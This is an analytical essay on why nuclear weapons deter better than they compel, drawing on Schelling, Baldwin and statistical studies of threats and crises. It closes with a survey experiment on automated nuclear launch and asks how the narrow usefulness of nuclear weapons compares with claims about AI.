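# Why nuclear weapons deter but rarely compel, and how their narrow usefulness compares with claims about AI

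## What makes a source of power narrow or broad

No state has used nuclear weapons in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Governments have kept building them, and scholars have argued for almost as long about what the owners gain. The usual answer is protection against attack. It is less clear that an arsenal helps its owner hold land, govern people or grow rich, and most research finds that arsenals rarely compel anyone to give something up. Writers now also draw on this debate when discussing artificial intelligence, which some expect to serve coercion, production and persuasion at once.

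Nine states own nuclear weapons. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) put the world total at 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles and could be used immediately or after some preparation. The rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. About 4,012 warheads were on missiles or at bases with operational forces, including 2,100 to 2,200 on ballistic missiles at high alert.

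| State | First test | Deployed | Military stockpile | Total, with retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1949 | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1945 | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 1964 | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 1960 | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 1974 | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | no acknowledged test | 0 | 90 | 90 |
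| North Korea | 2006 | 0 | 60 | 60 |

All of these figures are estimates, and some are shaky. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons. North Korea may have enough fissile material for 90 warheads or more, though it has probably assembled fewer. New START, the treaty under which Russia and the United States declared their long-range forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor. The world total still falls each year, but only because those two countries are scrapping old warheads. Usable stockpiles grew by roughly 130 warheads in the year to January 2026. Governments increasingly rely on the weapons as "instruments of national power", according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Political scientists have terms for describing which jobs an instrument is good for and which it is bad for.

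### Resources and what they convert into

A power resource is something an actor owns or controls, such as money, troops, warheads or computing capacity, that can help it get outcomes it wants. Whether something counts depends on the outcome. The political scientist David Baldwin noted in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979) that a pleasant smile may be enough to get the boss's attention, but a raise may take a threat to quit. Oil was not a power resource for states before the nineteenth century, because nobody had a use for it. By 1973, an Arab oil embargo could affect US foreign policy.

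Convertibility, which political scientists also call fungibility, is how readily an owner can use a power resource for different tasks, targets and situations. Money is the extreme case, since a person can use it to pay debts to a druggist, a bank and an insurance company. The owner of an oil field can likewise exchange it for a factory without much trouble. But a government that has the means to deter an atomic attack cannot exchange them for, to take Baldwin's example, the leadership of the Third World, because there is no political currency for the exchange. Some political resources are more convertible than others. Baldwin ranked time, information and a reputation for credible threats and promises fairly high, though none of them is nearly as convertible as money is in a market.

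A resource that gives power in one setting can be a handicap in another. Baldwin pointed out that a candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened the voters with nuclear attack would be sure to lose, and owning nuclear weapons makes it harder for a country to get one of its citizens elected Secretary-General of the United Nations.

Baldwin was arguing against the view that strong states fail because they lack the skill or will to use adequate resources. On that view, the United States lost in Vietnam through clumsy or spineless leadership. Baldwin preferred to explain such failures by resources that didn't suit the task, like those of a card player who "had a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker". His main complaint was that an analyst can defend any estimate of a country's power, however bad, by blaming its leaders afterwards. The complaint is fair, but it does not show that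 skill and will never matter, and a country can lose a war through both bad decisions and unsuitable weapons. Baldwin also accepted that his own approach gives up some theoretical simplicity, because the analyst has to specify who is trying to get whom to do what before saying anything about power.

This dispute matters for nuclear weapons because a bolder leader could gain more from the same warheads if timidity is the obstacle, but would only add danger if the weapon does not suit the task.

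### Tasks, targets and situations

A source of power is narrow if it works for few tasks or if its owner can use it in few situations, however strong it is in those cases. Its breadth depends on three things that are easy to confuse: how many tasks it can do, how many targets it works against, and how many situations its owner would dare to use it in.

A source of power can be broad in one respect and narrow in another. A fire extinguisher does only one job, but it works in anybody's kitchen and people use it without hesitation. Someone with compromising photographs may be able to get almost anything from the person in them but nothing from anyone else. A threat to resign can work on many employers and for many purposes, yet most people would risk it only a few times in a career. Baldwin used "scope" for the matters an actor can influence and "domain" for the people it can influence. Harold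 and Margaret Sprout, political scientists whose work he drew on, wanted analysts to specify the time, place and means as well.

The seizure of the *Pueblo* shows how a resource can be both overwhelming and narrow. In January 1968 North Korea, which had no nuclear weapons, captured this American intelligence ship and its crew, even though the United States had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. Baldwin observes that aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons may strengthen a state's ability to deter a nuclear attack and still be irrelevant to rescuing a ship at short notice. Bombing the harbour could have destroyed the ship too. North Korea kept the ship but released the 82 surviving crewmen after eleven months, when an American general signed an apology that he had disowned aloud just beforehand.

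The difficulty here came from the task and the situation. The task was to get something back intact, and the situation made nuclear war very unlikely, since the dispute was over one ship and the opponent was an ally of the Soviet Union. The target was not the obstacle, because North Korea had cities to lose like any other state. A larger arsenal would have changed neither the task nor the situation.

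### Taking things and threatening people

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling based his account of modern war on the difference between brute force and coercion. Brute force means taking or keeping something regardless of what the other side wants, while coercion means getting one's way by threat.

A bulldozer goes through an intersection by brute force. An ordinary driver who noses into the same intersection is using coercion, because he threatens damage, usually to both cars, and hopes that the other driver sees the threat and cares. The early Mongols used brute force when they killed the people they defeated so that they could never become a danger again. Genghis Khan later used coercion by marching captives ahead of his army, wives, fathers and favourite sons, so that anyone who resisted would be killing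 them first. The United States also used coercion at Mexico City in 1847, when its army captured the capital and traded it back for everything the United States wanted from the war.

Brute force can accomplish only what needs no help from the victim. Coercion can accomplish more because it gets the victim to cooperate. One of Schelling's examples is the "come-along" hold in unarmed combat, which hurts the prisoner until he starts walking, so that he gets to jail on his own legs. But coercion requires the victim to understand what the coercer wants and to believe that giving in will stop the pain, since someone who expects to die either way has no reason to comply.

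Nuclear weapons fall almost entirely on the coercive side of this line. In most earlier wars between comparable powers, an army had to win before it could do as it liked to the enemy's people, but nuclear weapons let a state do monstrous harm without winning first. They are much less useful for taking things. Schelling wrote that in 1966 nobody believed the Soviet Union could seize Chicago, but nobody doubted that it might destroy the city. He thought it virtually out of the question for the United States to conquer Russia and use its economy, unless the threat of disaster made the Russians comply. A state that wants anything from nuclear weapons beyond destruction therefore has to get it by influencing someone else's decision.

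Coercion has two forms. Deterrence is a threat meant to keep someone from starting something. Compellence is a threat meant to make someone change what they are doing or give something up. Schelling coined the word "compellence" in *The Art of Commitment*, the next chapter of the same book.

A driver who parks across a lane deters others from coming through, because they would have to choose to hit the car, while the parked driver only has to wait. The American garrison in West Berlin worked this way during the Cold War. Britain and France made a similar commitment in the Northwood Declaration of July 2025, which stated that any extreme threat to Europe would prompt a response from both of them.

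Cutting off something a target depends on can compel it, as when a landlord turns off the water and electricity to make a tenant leave. In June 1945, French troops under Charles de Gaulle had occupied the Aosta Valley, a part of northern Italy that France hoped to annex. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American military equipment or munitions until it left, and the French withdrew. A threat to fight an ally could hardly have achieved this. Withholding supplies worked because the French army depended on them, so American supplies were a strong resource, but only against the few targets that needed them.

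The line between deterrence and compellence can blur. A demand that an opponent stop something already under way closely resembles compellence, and once a war has started over a disputed territory, the two may become impossible to tell apart. Writers also use "coercion" in different senses. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) write in *Nuclear Coercion and Nuclear Skepticism* that nuclear weapons help with deterrence and self-defence but not with coercion, by which they mean roughly what Schelling called compellence. Schelling used "coercion" more broadly, to include deterrence.

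### Six tasks as a yardstick

General-purpose technologies are broad sources of power. They are used across most of an economy, keep improving and prompt further inventions. Electricity, for example, lights kitchens, cools milk and charges telephones. By the early 1840s, steam engines drove British mills, pulled British trains and carried the iron gunboat *Nemesis* up the Pearl River in the First Opium War. Much of the interest in AI rests on the view that it is also a general-purpose technology.

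Comparing a warhead with a technology like that takes a list of what governments want done. Six tasks cover most of it, and they differ in how much they require of other people.

| Task | What success looks like | What other people must do |
|---|---|---|
| Deterring attack | An enemy leaves the owner or its allies alone | Refrain from attacking |
| Compelling concessions | A government gives up land, money or a policy | Yield, often in public |
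| Taking and holding territory | The owner's forces occupy a place and stay | Nothing, if the force is strong enough |
| Controlling a population | People obey the authorities day after day | Comply in countless small ways |
| Producing wealth | Goods and services that people will pay for | Work, invest and trade |
| Winning persuasion or standing | Others change their minds or rank the owner higher | Believe or admire |

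The tasks overlap. An occupier who holds a province usually needs its inhabitants to obey, and a rich state can buy soldiers and broadcasters. The tasks' relative importance also depends on a state's situation. A small country beside a hostile neighbour may care mainly about the first row, while a government facing a rebellion at home will worry about the fourth.

For the same reason there is no sensible way to add the rows up. People have tried. Ray Cline, a former senior official of the Central Intelligence Agency, proposed a formula in the 1970s:

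perceived power = (population and territory + economy + military) × (strategic purpose + will)

Cline's measure gave the United States 35 units of power and the Soviet Union 67.5. He had scored American strategy at 0.3 and Soviet strategy at 0.8, so much of the gap came from a judgement about purpose rather than anything countable. Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, raises a similar objection to gross domestic product as a measure of power: Nigeria's rose by 89 per cent overnight in 2014, when the country revised its statistics, but no serious scholar thought Nigeria had become almost twice as powerful.

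Nuclear weapons can still serve as a well-documented benchmark for other sources of power. Eight decades of evidence can show whether great strength at one task has carried over to others. If it has not, the most destructive resource is not necessarily the most powerful, and researchers can look for the conditions that limited it and ask whether they apply to AI. The benchmark cannot establish how AI will behave, because it covers only one family of weapons, currently held by nine states. A technology that differs in the relevant respects may escape the limits of nuclear weapons or run into others.

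Kitchen also describes two mistakes to avoid when reading such a record. One is to confuse power with the things that produce it. A bottle of whiskey can make someone drunk, but only if somebody drinks it, and the effect depends on the drinker and the company. Similarly, warhead counts and AI models' scores on ability tests measure what a system can do, not what its owner can get other people to do. The other mistake is to equate power with its visible exercise. This is hard to avoid with deterrence, because there is no attack to observe whether the threat worked or the enemy never meant to attack.

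## Why a nuclear threat protects better than it extracts

Most theorists expect nuclear weapons to help a state that wants to be left alone far more than a state that wants its neighbour's land, even when both have the same warheads and can threaten the same damage. Part of their argument applies to all threats, and the rest is specific to nuclear weapons.

### Why demands are harder to enforce than prohibitions

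A state that wants to deter only has to wait, but one that wants to compel has to start something and keep it up until the other side gives way. This is because, as Schelling observed, starting an action is often the only way to become committed to it. The coercing state therefore needs an action it can bear for as long as the pressure takes to work. A blockade can meet that condition, but a nuclear attack hardly can.

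A state can threaten enormous damage if an adversary crosses a line, because it won't have to do any of that damage if the threat works. But a man who threatens to throw a large bomb unless somebody moves is hard to believe until he throws it, and by then the harm is done. Schelling illustrated this with a scene from the film *A High Wind in Jamaica*, in which a pirate captain puts a knife to a prisoner's throat to learn where the money is. The prisoner keeps quiet and the mate starts laughing, because the prisoner couldn't tell them where it is if the captain cut his throat.

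Demands also need a deadline. A warning like "Don't cross this line" can stand indefinitely, but a demand without a date gives the target no reason to act today. If the deadline is too short, the target cannot comply in time. Schelling's example of a mismatch was a threat to bomb Cuba next Thursday unless the Russians were out by next month. A demand also has to specify an amount, because "go back" leaves unclear how far the target must go, a problem that "stay where you are" avoids.

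The target also has to trust the coercer. A state that deters shows every day that it keeps its promise not to shoot at people who stay behind the line, but a state that demands a retreat of one mile cannot show in advance that it won't demand a second. Giving in to a demand is also conspicuous, and the humiliation makes complying harder. China never had to admit that American threats kept it away from Taiwan, but the Soviet Union could not claim in October 1962 that it had been about to remove its missiles from Cuba anyway.

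Compellence is still possible. President Kennedy avoided part of the difficulty in 1962 by placing warships around Cuba, which gave the Soviet government about two days to decide whether its ships would seek a collision. The navy could then wait, much as a deterring state does. Schelling's reasons also apply to threats with tanks or trade embargoes, so they cannot by themselves explain why nuclear threats would be especially poor at compelling.

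### What nuclear weapons add to the difficulty

Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) argue in *Standoffs* that nuclear compellence fails because a state cannot use nuclear weapons to seize what is in dispute, carrying out the threat would have severe consequences for the coercer, and the coercer's survival is seldom at stake.

Coercers often demand a city or a strip of land, and the owner may give it up without a fight if the coercer could take it anyway. Nuclear weapons seldom help a coercer take what it demands because using them may destroy it, as a nuclear strike might have destroyed the *Pueblo*.

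The coercer can threaten to destroy the target's capital city instead. Carrying out the threat would invite sanctions and isolation, push other governments to align against the attacker, and encourage some to build their own nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed target could also strike back. Leaders may have moral objections as well.

A government might accept all this to save itself, but a government that uses threats to coerce another usually wants something less vital, such as territory or a change in policy. When China demanded in 1979 that Vietnam end its occupation of Cambodia, the issue mattered to China, but its survival did not depend on it.

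The argument depends on all three facts. A coercer that could use nuclear weapons to capture a valuable province intact might accept some sanctions, and an opponent might well believe a threat from a regime about to fall. Sechser and Fuhrmann's reasoning therefore covers typical cases and might not apply to an unusual crisis.

### The target's choice

A simple rule shows where the difficulty lies. Let p be the probability, as the target sees it, that the coercer will carry out the threat. Let D be the damage that would follow and V the value of what the coercer demands, including any humiliation in handing it over. The target does better to give in when the expected damage is greater than the stake:

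concede if p × D > V

Suppose a state with nuclear weapons demands a border province from a neighbour that has none. The province is worth 50 to the neighbour, and a nuclear attack on its capital would cost it 1,000. The neighbour should concede if it thinks the chance of attack if it refuses is above 5 per cent. That threshold looks easy for the nuclear state to meet.

But once the neighbour has refused, attacking would leave the monopolist worse off. Say the province is worth 50 to the monopolist too, and it would lose 300 from the sanctions and hostility that follow a nuclear attack. Burning the capital would not even win it the province. The neighbour can work this out, and if it puts the chance of attack at 1 per cent, its expected loss from refusing is 10, while it keeps a province worth 50. Doubling the damage to 2,000 raises the expected loss only to 20.

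Ordinary troops can do better, without any help from the warheads. Suppose the monopolist's army would take the province nine times out of ten, in a war that did 20 in damage to each side. By refusing, the neighbour would now lose 65 on average: 45 from the likely loss of the province and 20 from the fighting. By handing it over, the neighbour would lose 50. It therefore has reason to yield, and the monopolist has reason to fight if it doesn't, since the monopolist would gain 45 on average and lose 20.

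Now suppose the neighbour has the nuclear weapons and the other state plans to conquer the neighbour's whole country, which it values at 200. If retaliation would do 1,000 worth of damage to the invader, it should not invade when it thinks the chance of retaliation is above 20 per cent. It may well think so, because a government about to lose its country has little reason to worry about sanctions. The threatened damage is the same as in the dispute over the province, but the threat is far more believable.

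A state with a nuclear monopoly cannot reliably make its threats work by asking for less. A demand for a fishing village worth 1 would succeed with only a 0.1 per cent chance of attack, but it is even harder to imagine a government using nuclear weapons over a fishing village than over something more valuable.

Schelling's point about assurances fits into the same rule. Let q be the chance that the coercer attacks even after the target has complied. Conceding then costs V plus q × D, and the condition becomes:

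concede if (p − q) × D > V

A threat therefore works only to the extent that complying makes the target safer. Raising the risk of an attack doesn't help the coercer if the risk rises whether or not the target complies.

### Brinkmanship and critical risk

Between two nuclear powers, a deliberate launch may amount to suicide, which makes the threat of one even harder to believe. Schelling's solution was "the threat that leaves something to chance". He imagined two mountaineers on one rope. Neither can plausibly threaten to jump, since both would die. But one can move closer to the edge, where either might slip, and the other may give in to get him back. In brinkmanship, a government likewise raises the shared risk that a nuclear war will start through an accident or a loss of control, rather than threatening to start one, and waits for the opponent to back down.

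How far a side will go depends on its critical risk, the highest chance of war that it would run before giving way. Set the loss from winning at 0. If a side stands firm and its opponent will back down unless war breaks out first, its expected loss is the risk of war multiplied by the cost of war. Standing firm is better than conceding as long as that product is smaller than the cost of conceding. So:

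critical risk = cost of conceding ÷ cost of war

This is the reverse of the target's rule. The neighbour in the dispute over the province had a critical risk of 50 ÷ 1,000, or 5 per cent.

| Side | Cost of conceding | Cost of war | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| State A after halving its war damage | 10 | 500 | 2% |
| State B, with far more at stake | 200 | 1,000 | 20% |

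In a crisis between A and B, each alert or naval encounter adds a little to the risk. A should give way once the risk passes 1 per cent, which is still far below B's limit. If both governments knew both limits, A would concede at once and nobody would face any danger. In practice they have to guess, and a leader may push on, believing the other side is about to stop.

### The case for a larger arsenal

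In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), the political scientist Matthew Kroenig argues that the table's second row explains why nuclear superiority helps states win crises. In his account, superiority works through its effect on resolve, meaning a state's willingness to risk nuclear war. A state that would suffer less in a nuclear war can stand firm for longer. Its losses might be smaller because it can destroy enemy missiles before launch or shoot them down, or because its opponent has few. A larger arsenal can also increase the opponent's losses, and so reduce the risk the opponent will accept.

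Kroenig developed the case in a 2018 book, *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy*. Goldgeier, Glaser and colleagues (2019) debated it with him in *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 25*. He started from the fact that the United States has kept thousands of nuclear weapons, although a few dozen on submarines would give it a second-strike force, one that could survive an attack and retaliate. The United States also protects more than thirty allies. President de Gaulle doubted that the Americans would trade New York for Paris, and the table shows why he might. The loss of an ally harms the protector less than it harms the ally, so the protector's critical risk is low. One way to raise it is to reduce the damage the protector would suffer in a war.

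A difference in stakes can outweigh this advantage. Halving the damage A would suffer raises its limit from 1 per cent to 2, still a tenth of B's. To match B, A would have to cut its losses in a nuclear war from 1,000 to 50. To lower B's limit to A's original 1 per cent instead, A would have to threaten B with damage of 20,000, twenty times as much as before.

The political scientist Charles Glaser doubts that damage can keep rising like that. Once tens of warheads have hit a country's major cities and transport hubs, and certainly once hundreds have, its economy and society may collapse, and a larger attack would add little damage. He accepts that the number of warheads matters below that level, for example between the United States and a North Korea with only a few missiles that can reach it. He expects resolve to depend on the stakes alone when two states can each wreck the other.

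Kroenig replied that millions of people would survive even an attack of that size, and that officials have a duty to protect them. He also pointed out that Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger worried about declining American superiority in the early 1970s, when the Soviet Union already had more than 10,000 warheads. Their concern is fair evidence that leaders care about the nuclear balance, but it does not show that superiority gives them a bargaining advantage, since leaders can want weapons that bring none.

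Kroenig compares a nuclear crisis to a game of chicken, in which he expects the smaller car to swerve first. Negeen Pegahi, another participant in the roundtable, asked why the driver of the larger car would be more willing to risk death just because her repair bill would be smaller. In terms of critical risk, a bigger car helps only if its driver is more likely to survive the crash. Pegahi also objected to measuring superiority by comparing warheads and casualties. If a country of a billion people would lose 34 million in a nuclear war and its opponent of 100 million would lose 33 million, the smaller country has the advantage in absolute losses, even though it would lose a third of its people and the larger one about 3 per cent.

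Even a real reduction in damage can make war more likely, because a better-protected government presses harder. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, concluded that missile defences would make a hostile state with few missiles more likely to back down in a crisis with the United States, but could also raise the risk of a nuclear attack on American soil. State A would originally accept up to a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000, an expected loss of 10. With the damage halved, it would accept up to a 2 per cent chance of losing 500, which is the same expected loss but twice the chance of war.

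The case for nuclear superiority is therefore stronger when one side could limit its losses than when each could destroy the other. In both situations, a state defending its own territory or government will often have more to lose by conceding than the state making the demand would lose by backing down. Brinkmanship then favours the defender, as ordinary nuclear threats do. The record of explicit demands also offers little evidence that superiority helps, since nuclear-armed challengers have not succeeded more often than others.

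### Attempts to repair credibility

If a nuclear threat is weak because nobody expects the coercer to carry it out, the coercer can try to change that expectation. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) lists four ways to do so: binding oneself irrevocably, putting up forfeits, making the victim unsure of what would be rational, and appearing irrational.

Leaders can give themselves something to lose by making a threat in public, because they may lose face at home if they don't act on it. The threat probably has to be explicit. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reviews earlier survey research on Americans, which found that the public punished leaders who backed down from explicit nuclear threats but not those who backed down from vague ones.

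What people now call the madman strategy is to appear irrational. Daniel Ellsberg, then a young strategist, lectured on "The Political Uses of Madness" in 1959, and according to the History News Network he spoke on blackmail and madness to Kissinger's seminar at Harvard. A leader who seems not to care about sanctions or retaliation might do what a sensible one would not. But the same reputation undermines his assurances, because a leader mad enough to attack over a province may also attack after getting it, or demand another. Appearing mad therefore raises both p and q in the rule for the target's choice. Nixon combined the pose with a nuclear alert in October 1969 but did not get the Soviet help over Vietnam that he wanted.

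Alerts raise the risk of accidents by bringing weapons closer to use. Governments can also give launch authority to lower-ranking officers, who might act when their leaders would not. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated this authority for various circumstances. Sechser and Fuhrmann doubt that such steps can solve the coercer's problem, because leaders prefer to keep control of events and know in advance that they will.

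It is also unclear how much risk an alert creates. Brinkmanship works only if there is a real chance of a war that nobody chooses. The historian Marc Trachtenberg questioned that assumption, and RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II 5* discusses it. Somebody usually still has to decide to launch. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system wrongly reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and did not pass it up the chain of command. The incident shows that machines can create such a danger and that a person can stop it.

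Automated launch would remove that person. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a partly automated system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Once activated, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it detected one and could not reach the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a bunker, so a human still took the last step. The system's purpose was retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz asked whether full automation could also make an aggressor's threats more credible.

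Participants in their survey experiments read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. They all first read that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft there, but had not mentioned nuclear weapons. They then read that he had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO did so. In one version, Putin would decide whether to launch. In the other, an artificial intelligence system would launch automatically, and British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on.

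In a September 2023 survey of 800 members of the British public, 35 per cent thought nuclear use more likely than not if NATO crossed the line after the vague warning, and 56 per cent thought so after an explicit threat. Support for using missiles and aircraft was 54 per cent after the vague warning and 45 per cent after the explicit threat. Automation added to the effect. When a computer would launch, rather than Putin deciding, people put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher, and 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 per cent.

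A second survey, of about 1,060 people in February 2024, left out the sentences that said whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more credible, but its effect on willingness to defy Russia was no longer statistically significant. In October 2024 Schwartz and Horowitz used the milder wording in a survey of 117 members of the British Parliament.

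| Average answer from MPs | Vague warning | Explicit threat, not automated | Explicit threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing it, on a 7-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of accidental nuclear use | no figure | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The MPs found the automated threat no more credible than the other explicit threat, but they were somewhat less willing to defy it. The share who supported crossing the line was about 9 percentage points lower on a simple count. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs were less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or thought a machine would give them a better excuse to voters for backing down.

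These results are better evidence that explicit threats can frighten people than that they can extract concessions. Putin's threat in the scenario is meant to stop NATO from acting, so it is largely a deterrent threat in support of a conquest, although one could also read it as a demand that NATO abandon its promise to defend Estonia. Participants also knew for certain that the automated system was on, whereas a real opponent would have to wonder whether somebody could still turn it off.

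Accidents are another problem. In the first survey, automation raised the perceived chance of a mistaken launch by more than 13 percentage points if NATO stayed behind the line. It raised the perceived chance of a launch if NATO crossed the line by about as much. By the rule for the target's choice, complying added no more safety than it did without automation, but respondents became more inclined to comply. They may have been reacting to the general danger rather than comparing the two risks. Explicit threats also increased support for military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament, so an aggressor who won the crisis might face a better-armed opponent later.

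Automation also suits prohibitions better than demands. A sensor can detect a missile launch, and a state can leave an automated retaliation system on indefinitely in the hope that nothing sets it off. To take a province from a neighbour in the same way, a government would have to set a date for launching its nuclear weapons, give up the ability to cancel the launch, and rely on a computer to recognise when the neighbour had handed over enough land.

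## What the statistics of threats and crises show

If nuclear weapons rarely help states extract concessions, demands by states that own them should succeed no more often than demands by states that don't. Political scientists have tested this by compiling lists of past threats and crises and comparing how they ended. Logan (2022) noted in *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It* that these studies have reached conflicting results. One reason is that researchers count different things. Some count every demand by a state that owns nuclear weapons, some count international crises, and a few count only demands that came with a nuclear threat.

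### Demands by states with nuclear weapons

Sechser and Fuhrmann's *Standoffs* uses Sechser's list of 210 compellent threats from 1918 to 2001. The list includes cases where a state demanded a material change in the status quo and threatened force, either in words or through actions such as troop movements. It leaves out demands between states already at war. States sometimes made a demand together, so the list contains 242 pairs of challenger and target. A threat counts as a success only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force.

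Challengers with nuclear weapons succeeded in 20 per cent of cases, compared with 32 per cent for challengers without them. The success rate was 16 per cent when only the challenger had nuclear weapons, and 33 per cent in all other cases.

Raw rates can mislead because states with nuclear weapons differ from other states in other ways too. Sechser and Fuhrmann used a statistical model that holds constant factors such as the conventional military balance, the two states' history of conflict, the stakes, and whether the challenger made a show of force. In the model, giving the challenger nuclear weapons lowers its predicted chance of success from 41 to 29 per cent. Against a target without nuclear weapons, the predicted chance is 24 per cent for a nuclear challenger and 40 per cent for a non-nuclear one. The overall drop of 12 points is not statistically significant, meaning chance could easily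 produce a gap of that size. The results provide no evidence that nuclear weapons help demands succeed, but they do not show that the weapons hurt either.

Sechser and Fuhrmann found that arsenal size did not predict whether a threat succeeded, whether they measured it by the number of warheads, which side had more, the ratio between the two arsenals or the numerical gap. They also tried looser definitions of success. One allowed the challenger to use some force, provided that fewer than 100 people died on the target's side, and another also accepted partial compliance. Neither these definitions nor dropping all threats before 1945 changed the results. Nuclear weapons also did not seem to make challengers bolder, since 78 per cent of those with nuclear weapons made a show of force, compared with 74 per cent of the others.

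Some threats failed even though the target had little to lose by giving in. The United States demanded the release of the *Pueblo* from North Korea in 1968, the merchant ship *Mayaguez* from Cambodia in 1975 and the embassy hostages in Tehran from Iran in 1979. All three threats failed, although none of the targets had nuclear weapons and letting the captives go would hardly have affected their security. During the 1980s South Africa, classified as a nuclear power in the data, could not make its much weaker neighbours stop supporting the African National Congress.

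Only ten of the pairs with a nuclear-armed challenger were successes, and they come from seven episodes. For example, the 1994 demand by the United States, Britain and France that Bosnian Serb forces withdraw their heavy artillery from Sarajevo appears in the list as three successes. Nobody made even an implied nuclear threat in any of the seven episodes except the Suez crisis of 1956 and the Cuban missile crisis.

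The main weakness of this evidence is that it counts challengers that had nuclear weapons, whether or not they threatened to use them. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, a draft from January 2024, Downes and Glaser examined 50 pairs from the same list in which the challenger had nuclear weapons, and found a nuclear threat in only six. When the United States told Haiti's rulers in 1994 to restore the elected president, for instance, it threatened only conventional force.

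Sechser and Fuhrmann tested an idea the American strategist Paul Nitze put forward in 1956, that nuclear weapons influence every dispute simply by existing. Their results count heavily against it. But they accept that the results cannot show how well nuclear threats work, because the list contains so few.

### Crises that nuclear states won

Researchers who reach more favourable conclusions about nuclear weapons have mostly used another source, the International Crisis Behavior database, which records how each state fared in crises around the world. In *Winning with the Bomb*, Beardsley and Asal (2009) examined crises from 1945 to 2000 and found that states with nuclear weapons were more likely to prevail when their opponents had none. These crises also tended to be much shorter than those between two non-nuclear states. When both sides had nuclear weapons, the advantage shrank or disappeared.

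Kroenig's data set had 52 entries from 20 crises between nuclear powers, starting with the Korean War and ending with the confrontation between India and Pakistan that began in 2001. He counted a state as successful only if it won outright, so compromises, stalemates and defeats were all failures. The side with more warheads was more likely to win, even after he accounted for conventional strength and for how states end up in nuclear crises.

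However, a state can win a crisis without gaining anything by threats. It may deter an attack, or fight and win. According to Sechser and Fuhrmann, roughly 85 per cent of the observations in the crisis database contain no coercive threat. They also object that many studies count the 1991 Gulf War as a success for the United States and its partners. The coalition won the war, but its threat had failed, because it had to fight after Iraq rejected its ultimatum to leave Kuwait.

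An odder case is the 1964 hostage rescue in the Congo, when American transport planes carried Belgian paratroopers to free hostages held by rebels. The database records a victory for the United States and a defeat for the Soviet Union, because the Soviet government had denounced the rescue. Kroenig's data therefore include it as a win by one nuclear power over another, although the United States made no demand of the Soviet Union and got no concession from it.

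Beardsley and Asal's finding is therefore compatible with *Standoffs*. A nuclear state might win more of its crises because opponents are afraid to attack it, or because it also has a strong army, yet still get little from its demands.

Kroenig thought the other side's data were faulty. In a 2013 post on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics, he argued that a new data set should broadly agree with what researchers already know, and that the list of compellent threats did not. In an earlier journal article that used the list, almost nothing predicted success except a show of force, and the other significant results linked success to weakness. Nuclear weapons made a challenger's threats less likely to work in 10 of 29 versions of the model, and conventional strength did so in seven. Taken at face value, Kroenig wrote, the results made military weakness "a key asset in coercive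 diplomacy".

One reader replied that the conventional balance was significant at the usual level in only one of the 69 models in the article's appendix. Kroenig answered that his main concern was the result for nuclear weapons. Strange results are a good reason to check a data set, but they do not prove it wrong, because strength can matter a great deal in disputes and still not predict which threats succeed.

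### Kroenig's crises under reanalysis

Kroenig's result depends on much less data than its 52 entries suggest. In *Survivability not Superiority*, Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013) pointed out that he entered each of 26 pairs of states twice, once from each side. If the United States beats the Soviet Union in a crisis, the Soviet Union's failure is not separate evidence.

Kroenig had tried to correct for this, but his file grouped the entries into 17 sets instead of 26. The mistake lowered the p-value, the probability that luck alone would produce a link at least this strong if superiority made no difference. Researchers usually want it below 5 per cent. Fixing the grouping raised it from about 0.3 per cent to about 4 per cent, and a better method for small samples raised it to about 7 per cent. The evidence that superiority helps is therefore much weaker than it first looked, although a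 p-value of 7 per cent does not show that superiority is useless.

Higgins and colleagues also disputed several of Kroenig's historical judgements. He had counted France as a nuclear power during the Berlin crisis of 1961, when it had no usable nuclear weapons, and Israel as one in 1967, although the director of the CIA said in May of that year that there were none in the Middle East. He had recorded the Soviet border clashes with China in 1969 as a Soviet victory, although they were listed as a stalemate in the crisis database. He also treated India as superior to Pakistan in 1999 and 2001, although estimates of the two arsenals overlapped.

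Deciding who won can be harder still. In a later crisis between India and Pakistan, according to the online publication South Asian Voices, India claimed that an air strike at Balakot had killed 300 terrorists, while Pakistan's prime minister said it had killed ten trees.

To test how much these disputes matter, Higgins and colleagues ran the analysis on hundreds of simulated data sets, in which each disputed entry had some chance of taking their value instead of Kroenig's. A chance of about 5 per cent was enough to make the effect of superiority insignificant, even at a looser threshold of 10 per cent. But the p-value was already 7 per cent before they changed any entries, so a small increase was enough to cross that threshold.

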